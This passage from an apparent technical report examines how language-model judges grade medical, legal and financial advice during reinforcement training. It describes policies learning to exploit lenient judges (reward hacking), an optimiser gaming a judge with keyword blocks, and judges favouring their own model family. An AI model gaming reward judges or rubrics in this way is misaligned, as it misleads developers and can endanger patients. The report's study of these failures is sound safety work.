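Patients are also poorly placed to catch what the judge missed. A programmer can run suspicious code, but someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together usually can't check the reply. DeLucia and colleagues point out that if the reply describes a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction, the patient has no sign that anything is missing. There may also be no doctor to correct the advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of advice on how urgently to seek care, cites a survey in which 41% of people who used AI for health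 information said a major reason was to decide whether to see a provider.

Feedback from outcomes is late or absent. A coding test returns a result in seconds, while a missed cancer may take months to show. The developer may never hear about it, because the conversation usually ends with the answer. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analysed 956 patient visits to a medical chatbot and found that 81.5% of conversations consisted of one message and one reply. Even a known outcome can mislead, since many people recover despite bad advice.

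Finally, a single model advises a great many people, and every copy of it tends to make the same mistakes, whereas mistakes vary from doctor to doctor. According to the Australian Psychological Society, OpenAI found that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the model responded badly to 1% of them, that would affect 12,000 people a week.

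### The arithmetic of averages

Suppose that emergencies make up 1% of questions and that a developer scores answers from 0 to 100. A missed emergency gets 0 and a recognised one gets 100. Training raises the average score on the other 99% of questions by half a point, but the share of emergencies that the model misses rises from 0.5% to 5%. The change in the mean score is

0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.045 × 100 = 0.495 − 0.045 = 0.45

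The mean improves by about 0.45 points. But among a million questions, 10,000 of which are emergencies, the number of missed emergencies rises from 50 to 500.

The mean would stay level only if each additional missed emergency subtracted 1,100 points, on a scale that only goes up to 100. Small changes to the weights won't produce a penalty that large, so some developers prefer rewards in which ordinary points can't make up for a critical failure.

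GRPO compares answers only within a question, but the same model answers all the questions, so a habit that earns points on the ordinary 99%, such as reassuring the reader, can carry over to emergencies. If the judge also approves reassuring answers there, nothing in the reward corrects the habit. This can happen in training without a larger average gain or a trade-off between groups of patients.

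A test on randomly chosen questions may not reveal the change. 1,000 such questions would include about ten emergencies, and a model that misses 5% of emergencies would have a 60% chance of getting all ten right. A test of 1,000 emergencies would show the difference, with about 50 misses instead of 5.

A similar pattern appears in a real product, although its cause is unknown. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool. According to *CARE-Bench*, the tool recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. It did well on cases of moderate urgency (NDTV, 2026), so a test made up mostly of those cases would have given it a good average score.

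### How often advice could cause severe harm

*First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of harmful advice. It tested finished models without training them against a judge, so its results can't show how much of the potential harm, if any, came from reward hacking.

The 100 basic cases come from written consultations at Stanford Health Care in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. The researchers changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. They then made ten variants of each case, with differences that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks in ten specialties.

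To cover the actions that a model might suggest, they asked eight language models for both appropriate and inappropriate ones, and condensed the results to 4,249 options. The project drew on 29 physicians. Three of them, including at least two specialists, rated each option independently on a nine-point scale:

- 7 to 9: a good answer recommends this, and leaving it out is an error of omission.
- 4 to 6: the benefit is uncertain, and neither choice counts as harmful.
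- 1 to 3: a good answer does not recommend this, and doing so is an error of commission.

The ends of the scale, 1 and 9, stand for potential severe harm, 2 and 8 for moderate harm, and 3 and 7 for mild harm. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it dropped one level.

One study tested 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that look up medical sources. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any system's.

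These rates assume that a doctor follows the advice exactly and adds nothing to it, so they don't measure actual injury. The automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other, but it often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without being told. Most of the cases were puzzling but not urgent, so the rates may not apply to emergencies or to simple questions from patients.

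Errors of commission can still be serious, and they can come with a lot of good advice. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether treatment could continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose with preventive drugs, a slower infusion and frequent monitoring. A judge that gave credit for each precaution might well score Gemini's answer higher.

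### From a list of failures to a harm table

A harm table has one row for each failure and sets a limit on how often the judge may approve it. The method used for NOHARM, in which several models propose right and wrong actions and doctors decide which matter, is a good way to start the list. Since most severe errors in that study were omissions, many rows should name something an answer might leave out.

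The table also needs rows for excessive caution. In *IatroBench*, GPT-5.2 returned no text in 86 of 600 responses, nearly always after using up its output limit. A blank answer would count as safe in a table that listed only dangerous statements. Some harms are not physical. The physicians who rated the NOHARM options ignored financial harm, while *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) includes economic harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy among its seven dimensions.

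Severity levels need written definitions. Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the importance of the same clinical details without definitions, and the models' agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Two graders with a written rubric reached 0.66, although they were a different pair of models and graded a different set of details.

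Severity weights are a poor substitute for the table. *First, do NOHARM* weights mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24 in its overall score, but the researchers chose these weights because they gave stable rankings of the models, not because 24 mild errors do as much damage as one severe error.

For each row, the developer then estimates how many questions in a million could lead to the failure, preferably from real conversations, because benchmarks often contain far more difficult cases than everyday use. The next estimate is detectability, meaning the chance that someone catches the mistake before it does harm. Doctors and whoever is responsible for the product have to decide how many uncaught failures they would tolerate. The limit for the judge is

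maximum false-acceptance rate = tolerated uncaught failures / (questions at risk × chance that nobody catches the failure)

The false-acceptance rate here is how often the judge approves an answer that has the failure. All numbers in the following table are invented, including the tolerated rates.

| Failure | Severity | Questions at risk per million | Chance someone catches it | Tolerated uncaught failures per million | Maximum false-acceptance rate |
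|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses an emergency | severe | 10,000 | 0% | 50 | 0.5% |
| Leaves out a dangerous drug interaction | severe | 20,000 | 50% | 100 | 1% |
| Gives ten times the right dose | severe | 5,000 | 80% | 20 | 2% |
| Sends someone to emergency care needlessly | moderate | 300,000 | 0% | 15,000 | 5% |
| Leaves out routine follow-up | mild | 200,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 10% |

The tenfold dose has a looser limit than the missed emergency because a pharmacist would probably notice it. If the model's users can buy the drug without a pharmacist, that row needs a tighter limit. The limit for missed emergencies would keep them at 50 per million, as in the earlier example.

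The formula assumes that the policy will make the mistake on every question where the judge would approve it, and on no others. This is pessimistic if training never reaches some of the judge's errors. It is too optimistic if one phrase makes the judge approve the failure on any question, since the policy could learn to use that phrase everywhere. A developer who finds such a phrase for a severe failure has to fix it even if the judge's average rate is within the limit. Developers can use exposure to decide which rows to worry about first.

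The limits are demanding compared with what judges achieve now. Mahmoud and colleagues' 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini is a share of all verdicts. It would be higher as a share of the criteria that should have failed, which is the measure the table uses. The gap is wider for omissions. Fox and colleagues improved detection by having a model list the facts in a consultation and check the note for each one, but their more sensitive method still missed 63% of the notes with omissions, while the table might allow 1% for a severe omission. Those were clinical notes, not advice to patients, but a developer shouldn't expect a general question such as "is anything missing?" to meet the limit.

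### Law, finance and mental health

Most of the reasons for concern also apply to legal and financial advice. A client often can't tell that an answer has left out a filing deadline, and the consequences may appear years later. Many losses are only financial, and a court can sometimes reverse a mistake, so the severity column would differ.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of rubrics for finance and law. The 182 professionals recruited for it wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, with 19,356 criteria in total. About a quarter of the finance tasks and nearly half of the legal ones are questions that a non-expert might ask. The professionals put each criterion into one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, before choosing its exact weight. A developer could start the list of failures with the criteria in the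 highest and lowest levels.

The common problems that Akyürek and colleagues found resemble those in medicine: wrong judgments, and correct conclusions with incomplete or unclear reasoning. When they compared judges with experts on 101 tasks, the judge they chose, o4-mini, agreed with the experts (average kappa 0.60) about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.59). Because this comparison pooled all the criteria, a judge could match the experts overall and still miss the few errors that would ruin a client.

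The legal scores have risen since then. The best model in 2025 scored about 50 out of 100 on the full set, and the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard was 61 in December 2026. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43 on it, below the much older GPT-5 at 49. Newer models may give worse legal answers, or o4-mini may give less credit to the way they write, and the scores alone can't show which.

There is little evidence about training. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) sorts criteria from a legal benchmark, PLawBench, into roles such as core requirements and penalties so that they can be used in a reward, which suggests that rubric training is reaching law. *ProfBench* has more than 7,000 expert judgements of whether answers in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry meet a criterion. Its developers had to correct for judges favouring their own answers, a bias that could matter if a policy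 and its judge come from the same model family. Neither result shows a policy learning to exploit a judge in these fields. The direct measurements by Mahmoud and colleagues cover medicine and science.

Mental health is closer to the main medical case, and there is more evidence about the chatbots' answers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 written cases at four levels of urgency. The chatbots recommended too little urgency in 35 of 430 trials (8.1%) on cases that at least three quarters of clinicians considered emergencies. They did worst on cases of intermediate urgency, with 19.6% accuracy, and often overstated the urgency of less urgent cases. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, did best on moderate cases, so a developer can't assume that a harm table for physical illness will suit mental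 health.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. That leaves 20% to 35% of the earlier failures, and readers can't tell from the percentages whether those are mild or severe.

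## Testing a judge before training against it

The harm table limits how often a judge may approve each kind of failure. To test a candidate judge against those limits, the developer needs answers whose faults physicians have already identified, including enough harmful ones to measure how often the judge approves them, even if it rarely does.

### The test, step by step

1. Collect answers from the model that is about to be trained, and ask at least two physicians to label each one independently, criterion by criterion.
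2. Add harmful answers until every row of the harm table has enough of them.
3. Run the judge on all the answers and calculate, for each row, the share of harmful answers that it approves.
4. Train the policy briefly against the judge, collect new answers from it and repeat the measurement.

Labels are the main cost of testing a judge. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* reports that senior doctors in Rwanda received about $9 for each answer they rated. At that price, three labels on each of 300 answers cost about $8,300, and doctors in richer countries would probably charge more.

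Developers often adjust a judge's instructions until it agrees better with physicians, and they then need to test it on different cases. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) built a judge for second opinions on difficult hospital cases, with ratings from six physicians on 110 cases. They tuned the instructions for each criterion separately on 80 cases and held back the other 30 for testing. They kept all the answers about one patient on the same side of the split so that they wouldn't test the instructions on patients they had used for tuning.

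A developer can collect harmful answers faster by asking only questions that could lead to the failure, sampling many answers to each and keeping the bad ones. Waiting for them to turn up takes too long. If 1% of questions describe an emergency and the model misses 5% of those, finding 600 missed emergencies would take 1.2 million answers. The developer can also edit a single fault into a good answer, much as Fox and colleagues compared clinical notes with and without one error. Physicians still have to confirm that the edited answer is harmful, and an edited fault may be easier or harder to spot than one a model makes by itself.

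The false-acceptance rate is calculated only from harmful answers, so adding more harmful answers of the same kind does not distort it. Over-sampling does change overall accuracy, which then no longer describes how the judge would do on everyday answers. The developer should also measure how often the judge rejects good answers, because these rejections let the unsafe answers take over in the earlier worked example.

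The fourth step is needed because training changes the answers, so an unchanged judge can become less accurate. After a short pilot run, physicians should concentrate on the answers the judge scored highest, since training reinforces those.

A developer can also replace the pilot run with a cheaper test that needs no training. The developer samples, say, 64 answers to each question from the starting model, and physicians label only the answer the judge scores highest. This can work as a substitute because picking the top-scoring answers also applies optimisation pressure.

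### Why overall agreement misleads

Suppose physicians mark 77% of criteria as met. A judge that always answers "met" agrees with them 77% of the time and catches nothing.

The 77% figure comes from *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), which compared five judges for an offline assistant that answers questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Each judge gave verdicts on 6,853 combinations of a question, an answer and a criterion that physicians had already labelled. Where the physicians agreed with each other, the share of met criteria was higher, at 85.2%, and a judge that always answered "met" would have beaten three of the five judges.

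One remedy is macro-F1, which gives met and not-met criteria equal weight however common they are. For the met criteria, precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of truly met criteria that the judge marks as met. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of this F1 and a second one, calculated the same way for the not-met criteria. With 77% of criteria met, the judge that always answers "met" has an F1 of 0.87 on the met criteria and 0 on the not-met criteria, so its macro-F1 is about 0.44.

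A developer can also look at the two kinds of criteria separately. The table gives Ren's results for the criteria on which physicians agreed. The macro-F1 column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Judge | Overall agreement | Agreement on met criteria | Agreement on not-met criteria | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0.46 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.74 |
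| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.64 |

Among the five real judges, the more often a judge agrees with the physicians overall, the fewer unmet criteria it catches. Llama-4 Maverick agrees most often but wrongly accepts 55% of the unmet criteria. GPT-5 agrees least often and wrongly accepts 18%.

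A judge that always answers "met" gets a low macro-F1, but the two most lenient real judges still rank highest on this measure. GPT-5 loses points for rejecting 30% of the criteria that physicians considered met. A good macro-F1 is therefore not enough either, and the developer has to check the false-acceptance rate itself.

Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, largely because its share of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians'. That makes sense for a benchmark, where overly strict and overly lenient verdicts partly cancel out in the average. In training, the policy moves towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts, so the errors don't cancel out. Even GPT-5's 18% is well above the limits in the harm table, although it covers all kinds of criteria, not just the dangerous ones.

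For criteria with negative points, the dangerous mistake is a wrong verdict of "not met" rather than "met". If the criterion is "gives a medicine dose without knowing the baby's weight", a wrong "not met" means the judge missed the harm. The developer should reverse these verdicts before calculating false acceptances, or the two kinds of mistake will be mixed.

### How many harmful answers the test needs

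Suppose physicians have labelled 300 answers as missing an emergency, and the judge approves none of them. It might still approve such an answer occasionally. If its true false-acceptance rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no approvals among 300 answers would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The result rules out approval rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, if the judge approves no harmful answers, the highest plausible rate is about 3 divided by the number of harmful answers tested. If the judge approves even one, the developer needs over 50% more harmful answers to rule out the same rates.

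| Failure | Limit from the harm table | Failing answers needed if the judge approves none | Needed if it approves one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses an emergency | 0.5% | 600 | 950 |
| Leaves out a dangerous drug interaction | 1% | 300 | 475 |
| Gives ten times the right dose | 2% | 150 | 240 |
| Sends someone to emergency care needlessly | 5% | 60 | 95 |
| Leaves out routine follow-up | 10% | 30 | 50 |

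Published checks of judges are often small. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, four clinicians checked the judge's scores on nine answers, chosen to cover a range of tasks and quality. Even if a judge makes no mistakes on nine answers, its error rate could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. A developer learns less from ten versions of each of 30 cases than from 300 separate cases, because a judge that gets one version of a case wrong will probably get the other nine wrong too.

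The result also holds only for answers like those tested. Suppose the developer made all 300 test answers by deleting the advice to call an ambulance. The judge might reject every one and still approve an answer that mentions the ambulance in its last line, after four paragraphs of reassurance. If training leads the policy to write answers like that, the 1% figure no longer applies.

### What comparisons with clinicians have found

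Some studies have found that model judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. OpenAI reported this for GPT-4.1, the judge used in HealthBench, using macro-F1 to measure both kinds of agreement.

The judges did even better in *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026). The paper adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare, and pairs of physicians independently judged a model's answers. After the team settled the disagreements, 997 verdicts on 77 conversations remained. The best of nine judge configurations scored 0.851 on a balanced F1 and the worst scored 0.795, while physicians scored 0.756 when compared with each other.

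The best judge was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, with its reasoning mode switched off. It scored slightly lower with reasoning on. When it graded the same answer again on unchanged criteria, it gave a different verdict 7.3% of the time, so a developer should run the judge several times on each test answer.

Agreement was higher still in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, which covers patients' questions about surgery. The judge and the physicians sorted real exchanges between patients and an AI into the same four categories and agreed on 93.1% of the exchanges (kappa 0.852).

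Other studies have found judges too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted roughly the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A good answer should point out that something is missing, ask about it or qualify its advice. Four models answered each conversation, and the same four judged all 200 answers on this criterion only. Two independent clinicians rated 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided.

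One clinician approved 52% of the 50 answers and the other approved 70%. The approval rates for the models were 84% for GPT-5.5, 80% for Claude Opus 4.8, 72% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 66% for Grok 4.3. The stricter clinician rejected 24 answers, and GPT-5.5 approved 17 of those, a false-acceptance rate of 71%. The more lenient clinician rejected 15, and GPT-5.5 approved 9 of those, a rate of 60%.

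All four judges approved 31 of the answers, and the stricter clinician rejected 8 of those. A developer who used a panel of strong models instead of physicians to save money would have counted those 8 as safe.

GPT-5.5 was also more lenient than the other three judges on its own answers, approving 86% of them compared with their average of 70%. About 10 percentage points of the difference remained after Afrasyab allowed for GPT-5.5's general leniency, though with so few answers this could be chance. If the policy and the judge come from the same model family, the test needs to include answers from that family.

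The study is small, and the deletions were crude. Most cut a word in half, and some left a question that a model could still answer. But the judges' leniency doesn't seem to come from the poorly made questions, because the gap between the judges and the clinicians was wider on the 28 answers where Afrasyab thought important clinical information really was missing.

A judge in *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* showed smaller signs of leniency. It scored ten cases between 0.1 and 0.5 points higher than rheumatologists did, on a scale from 1 to 3. The difference for safety was 0.2.

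In *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the model judges were stricter than clinicians on safety and assessing urgency. The Amazon team tested assistants that talk with a simulated patient and can book appointments or request prescriptions. Two models scored each conversation from 1 to 5 in six areas, and the researchers averaged the two models' scores. Eight licensed clinicians, divided between the clinical and the practical areas, scored 75 of the conversations. On average, the models scored safety 0.95 points lower than the clinicians did, and assessing urgency 0.52 points lower.

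Vatanparvar and colleagues consider this bias desirable because a strict judge is more likely to flag a problem than to miss one. But an average doesn't show how often the judge misses a problem. The two models could mark down many acceptable conversations by a point and still approve one in which the assistant overlooked an overdose.

How the 75 conversations were chosen may also explain part of the gap. The researchers covered the full range of scores and gave priority to the extremes, presumably using the models' own scores. Most conversations score well on safety, so this sample includes an unusually large number that the models scored low, some of them by mistake. Clinicians would score the mistaken ones higher.

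*Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared five LLM judges with six clinicians on real questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Both groups scored answers written by people and by models on 11 criteria. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four criteria, and combining judges added one more. GPT-5 was consistently too critical and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient. The judges also did markedly worse in Kinyarwanda than in English, so good results in English don't show that a judge will be reliable in another language.

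### Why the findings differ

The choice of model explains some of the differences, since GPT-5 was the strictest judge in Ren's comparison and too critical in the Rwandan one. But it can't explain all of them, because the two models that scored more strictly than clinicians in *PatientAgentBench*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were the two most lenient judges in Afrasyab's study.

The instructions probably matter more. Afrasyab's judges had to decide whether an answer handled missing information appropriately, but they had no list of what was missing, so an answer that ended with a general caution could easily pass. Vatanparvar and colleagues gave their judges 102 criteria and named failures that force the lowest score, such as not giving a suicidal patient a crisis line number. A model can apply such a rule literally, while a clinician might forgive the omission if the assistant handled the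 rest well.

This explanation fits the result for surgical patients, where a narrow task with four defined categories produced the closest agreement. It also fits Fox and colleagues' finding that judges detect wrong statements far more often than omissions. If it is right, a developer can make a lenient judge stricter by naming the missing item in the criterion. But the studies differ in many other ways, and none tested the same judge on the same answers with both vague and precise instructions.

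The studies also compare the judges with different kinds of human verdicts. Hisada and colleagues used verdicts that a team had discussed and settled, Ren's table covers only criteria on which physicians agreed, and Afrasyab reports results for each clinician separately. Leaving out disputed cases makes any judge look better because those cases are usually harder.

### When the physicians disagree

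The model judges' higher score in the Japanese result doesn't show that they are better than physicians, because the two scores measure different things. The judges were compared with the settled verdicts, but each physician was compared with another physician, so the physicians' score includes the mistakes of both.

Suppose each physician gives the settled verdict with probability a, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

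a² + (1 − a)² = 0.756

This gives a ≈ 0.86. A single physician would then match the settled verdicts about as often as the best judge does. The calculation simplifies by assuming independent mistakes, but it shows that most of the judges' apparent lead could come from the comparison itself.

Physicians can disagree so much about safety that it means little for a judge to match their level of agreement with each other. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) had a judge choose the better of two answers to difficult cases written by clinicians. On 576 pairs for which all the clinicians preferred the same answer overall, the judge's agreement with them was moderate (kappa 0.58). When the question was which answer was safer, the judge's agreement with the clinicians fell to 0.31, the same as the clinicians' agreement with each other.

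A judge that does as well as a physician by this measure could still be a poor one to train against, because agreement scores don't separate random mistakes from the systematic ones that a policy can learn to exploit.

Disagreement among physicians also limits how small an error rate the test can detect. If 5% of 300 answers labelled harmful are actually fine, a perfect judge would approve 15 of them and fail a test that allows it to approve at most 1%. For severe harms, the developer therefore needs several physicians to label each answer and discuss every case where they disagree. The developer should report answers that remain disputed as a separate group and not count them as the judge's mistakes.

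Some disagreements between clinicians have no correct resolution. Afrasyab's two clinicians approved 52% and 70% of the same answers, which may reflect different views of how much uncertainty to share with a patient. Averaging their labels would hide this difference. Whoever is responsible for the product has to decide which standard the judge should apply, because training will push the policy towards it.

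### What a test before training can't show

A judge can do well on a small test because the developer tuned it on the same answers. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated the quality of computer code from 1 to 5. After being tuned on 15 directories of code, it matched the reference rating exactly on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 directories, which included those 15, it matched on 51.9%.

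Tuning may not be the only cause. With 15 directories, 80% means 12 correct ratings, a result consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Senior engineers had also rated only those 15 directories, while a model adjusted to match the engineers rated the other 39. Whatever the cause, the 80% poorly predicted how the judge would do on new material.

Rewriting the judge's instructions barely helped. Over four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions and added rules for known faults, but agreement on the full set stayed between 43% and 46%. It rose to 51.9% only when the judge had to write its reasons before giving a score.

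A larger test with separate tuning cases would fix these problems, but it would still measure the judge on answers that nobody had optimised against it. All the comparisons with clinicians described here used answers from people or finished models, not from a policy partway through training against the judge.

Another of Wahi's systems reviewed contracts for clauses that broke company policy, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. An automatic optimiser rewrote the system's instructions to raise the score. Because the judge gave credit for certain keywords, the optimiser arrived at instructions that made every explanation begin with a block of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding bad clauses. A test of the judge on the original explanations would have included few, if any, like these.

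Accuracy before training also may not predict which judge will hold up during training. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exposure predicted exploitation far better than the judge's accuracy did. Labelled answers from the starting policy give a first estimate of exposure, but a set of 300 hand-picked harmful answers doesn't, because it doesn't show how often the policy would have written them.

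## Choosing between a weak and a strong judge

A developer who has tested several judges will often have to choose between a cheap one and an expensive one that makes fewer mistakes. The most direct way to find out how much the difference matters is to train the same model twice, changing only the judge, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.

### One model trained with two judges

The main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, went through four GRPO training runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the other used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The questions, rubrics and settings were the same for both judges.

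GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed the reference panel and graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics.

Mahmoud and colleagues chose the two training judges by comparing several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority vote on the starting model's answers to 1,000 medical questions. The percentages are shares of all verdicts.

| Candidate judge | Agreement with the panel | False acceptances | False rejections |
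|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

During training, they tracked the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects, which they call the exploitation rate. The policy answers the same 300 test questions at every check. For each criterion, w is its weight, and

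- N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise
- J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion now, and 0 otherwise

exploitation rate = sum of (w × N × J) / sum of (w × N)

Suppose that, on the fever question, the judge newly credits the advice on same-day care (8 points) and the warning signs (3 points), and the whole panel rejects only the advice on same-day care. The exploitation rate for this question is 8/11, or 73%. If even one panel member had accepted that advice, the rate would have been zero, so the measure is conservative.

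If a policy loses a criterion at one check and regains it at the next, the criterion counts as newly credited again. The rate therefore describes what training is currently rewarding, not the share of the final model's credits that are wrong.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
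| HealthBench score before medical training | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Best HealthBench score | 29.3% (step 200) | 31.9% (step 350) |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The 39% is much higher than the 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts that were false acceptances because the starting model's answers satisfied only about 29% of the rubric weight, which left few correct credits to earn. If GPT-4o-mini missed 6.8 of those 29 points and wrongly added 10.3, nearly a third of its credits were wrong before training began. The same rough calculation gives 16% for the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. Its share of wrong credits stayed at about that level during training, while the weak judge's share kept growing.

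Training against the weak judge still improved the policy. The panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Its HealthBench score, which GPT-4.1 graded on 1,000 conversations, rose and fell in a similar way. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy lost 25% of its HealthBench gain after the peak, although their published scores give 19%. The final model was better than the starting one on both measures, so this was reward hacking only in the wider, everyday sense.

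GPT-4o-mini's scores were highest at or near the end of the run, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen no reason to stop earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that uses the policy's own probabilities and doesn't need a panel.

### How the judges went wrong

Across the four runs, the training judges wrongly credited 53,447 criteria. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main kinds. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 leave all medical content out of the descriptions, so the examples here come from elsewhere.

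- **Partial credit (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts and the judge settles for some of them. For example, it asks the answer to list the warning signs of meningitis and to tell the parent to call an ambulance if any appear. The answer only lists the signs.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge credits something that the answer never says. In a real case, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge counted this as asking.
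- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related statement in place of the required one. An example is "see a doctor if you are worried" where the criterion requires same-day care for a very young baby.

The stent case comes from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), which also tested whether a judge's credit depends on the required content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training, deleting everything that met the criterion and leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general statements instead, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. These figures assume that GPT-5.5 removed all the relevant content.

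Partial credit is hard to prevent by instruction. The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs were told to credit a criterion only if every part was met, but partial credit was still the most common kind of error. The instructions made one exception, for criteria that introduce a list with "such as" or "including", where one item is enough. An answer that names a single warning sign could then pass a criterion that lists five. The panel followed the same instructions, so this would not count as a mistake in the exploitation rate.

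GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Training seems to have increased mistakes the judges were already making, so a developer can look for all three kinds in the starting model's answers before training. With so few categories, though, new exploits could have been classed as an old kind of error.

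### What the strong judge did not fix

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the untrained model with those from the medical policy trained under gpt-oss-120b. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

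The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, without seeing the rubrics:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. On the correctness scale, 5 means one or two minor errors and 3 means three or four errors, so the average answer moved about halfway from the first level to the second. The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. A longer answer covers more criteria but also makes more claims that can be wrong.

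The instructions for this comparison may have exaggerated the preference for the untrained model. They told the panel to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which is reasonable for medical advice but not neutral. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench conversations, where the panel preferred the untrained model in 57% of the pairs that had a clear winner both with and without the rubric. The overall rating there fell by only 0.24 points.

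Safety barely changed in either comparison. This is mildly reassuring, but an average over ordinary questions could hide a rise in rare, severe failures, as in the earlier example of missed emergencies.

The strong judge limited the damage. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and by 0.95 in the one with the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that gaps in the rubrics caused the remaining decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in another medical experiment but traced it to how the points are added up, not to missing criteria.

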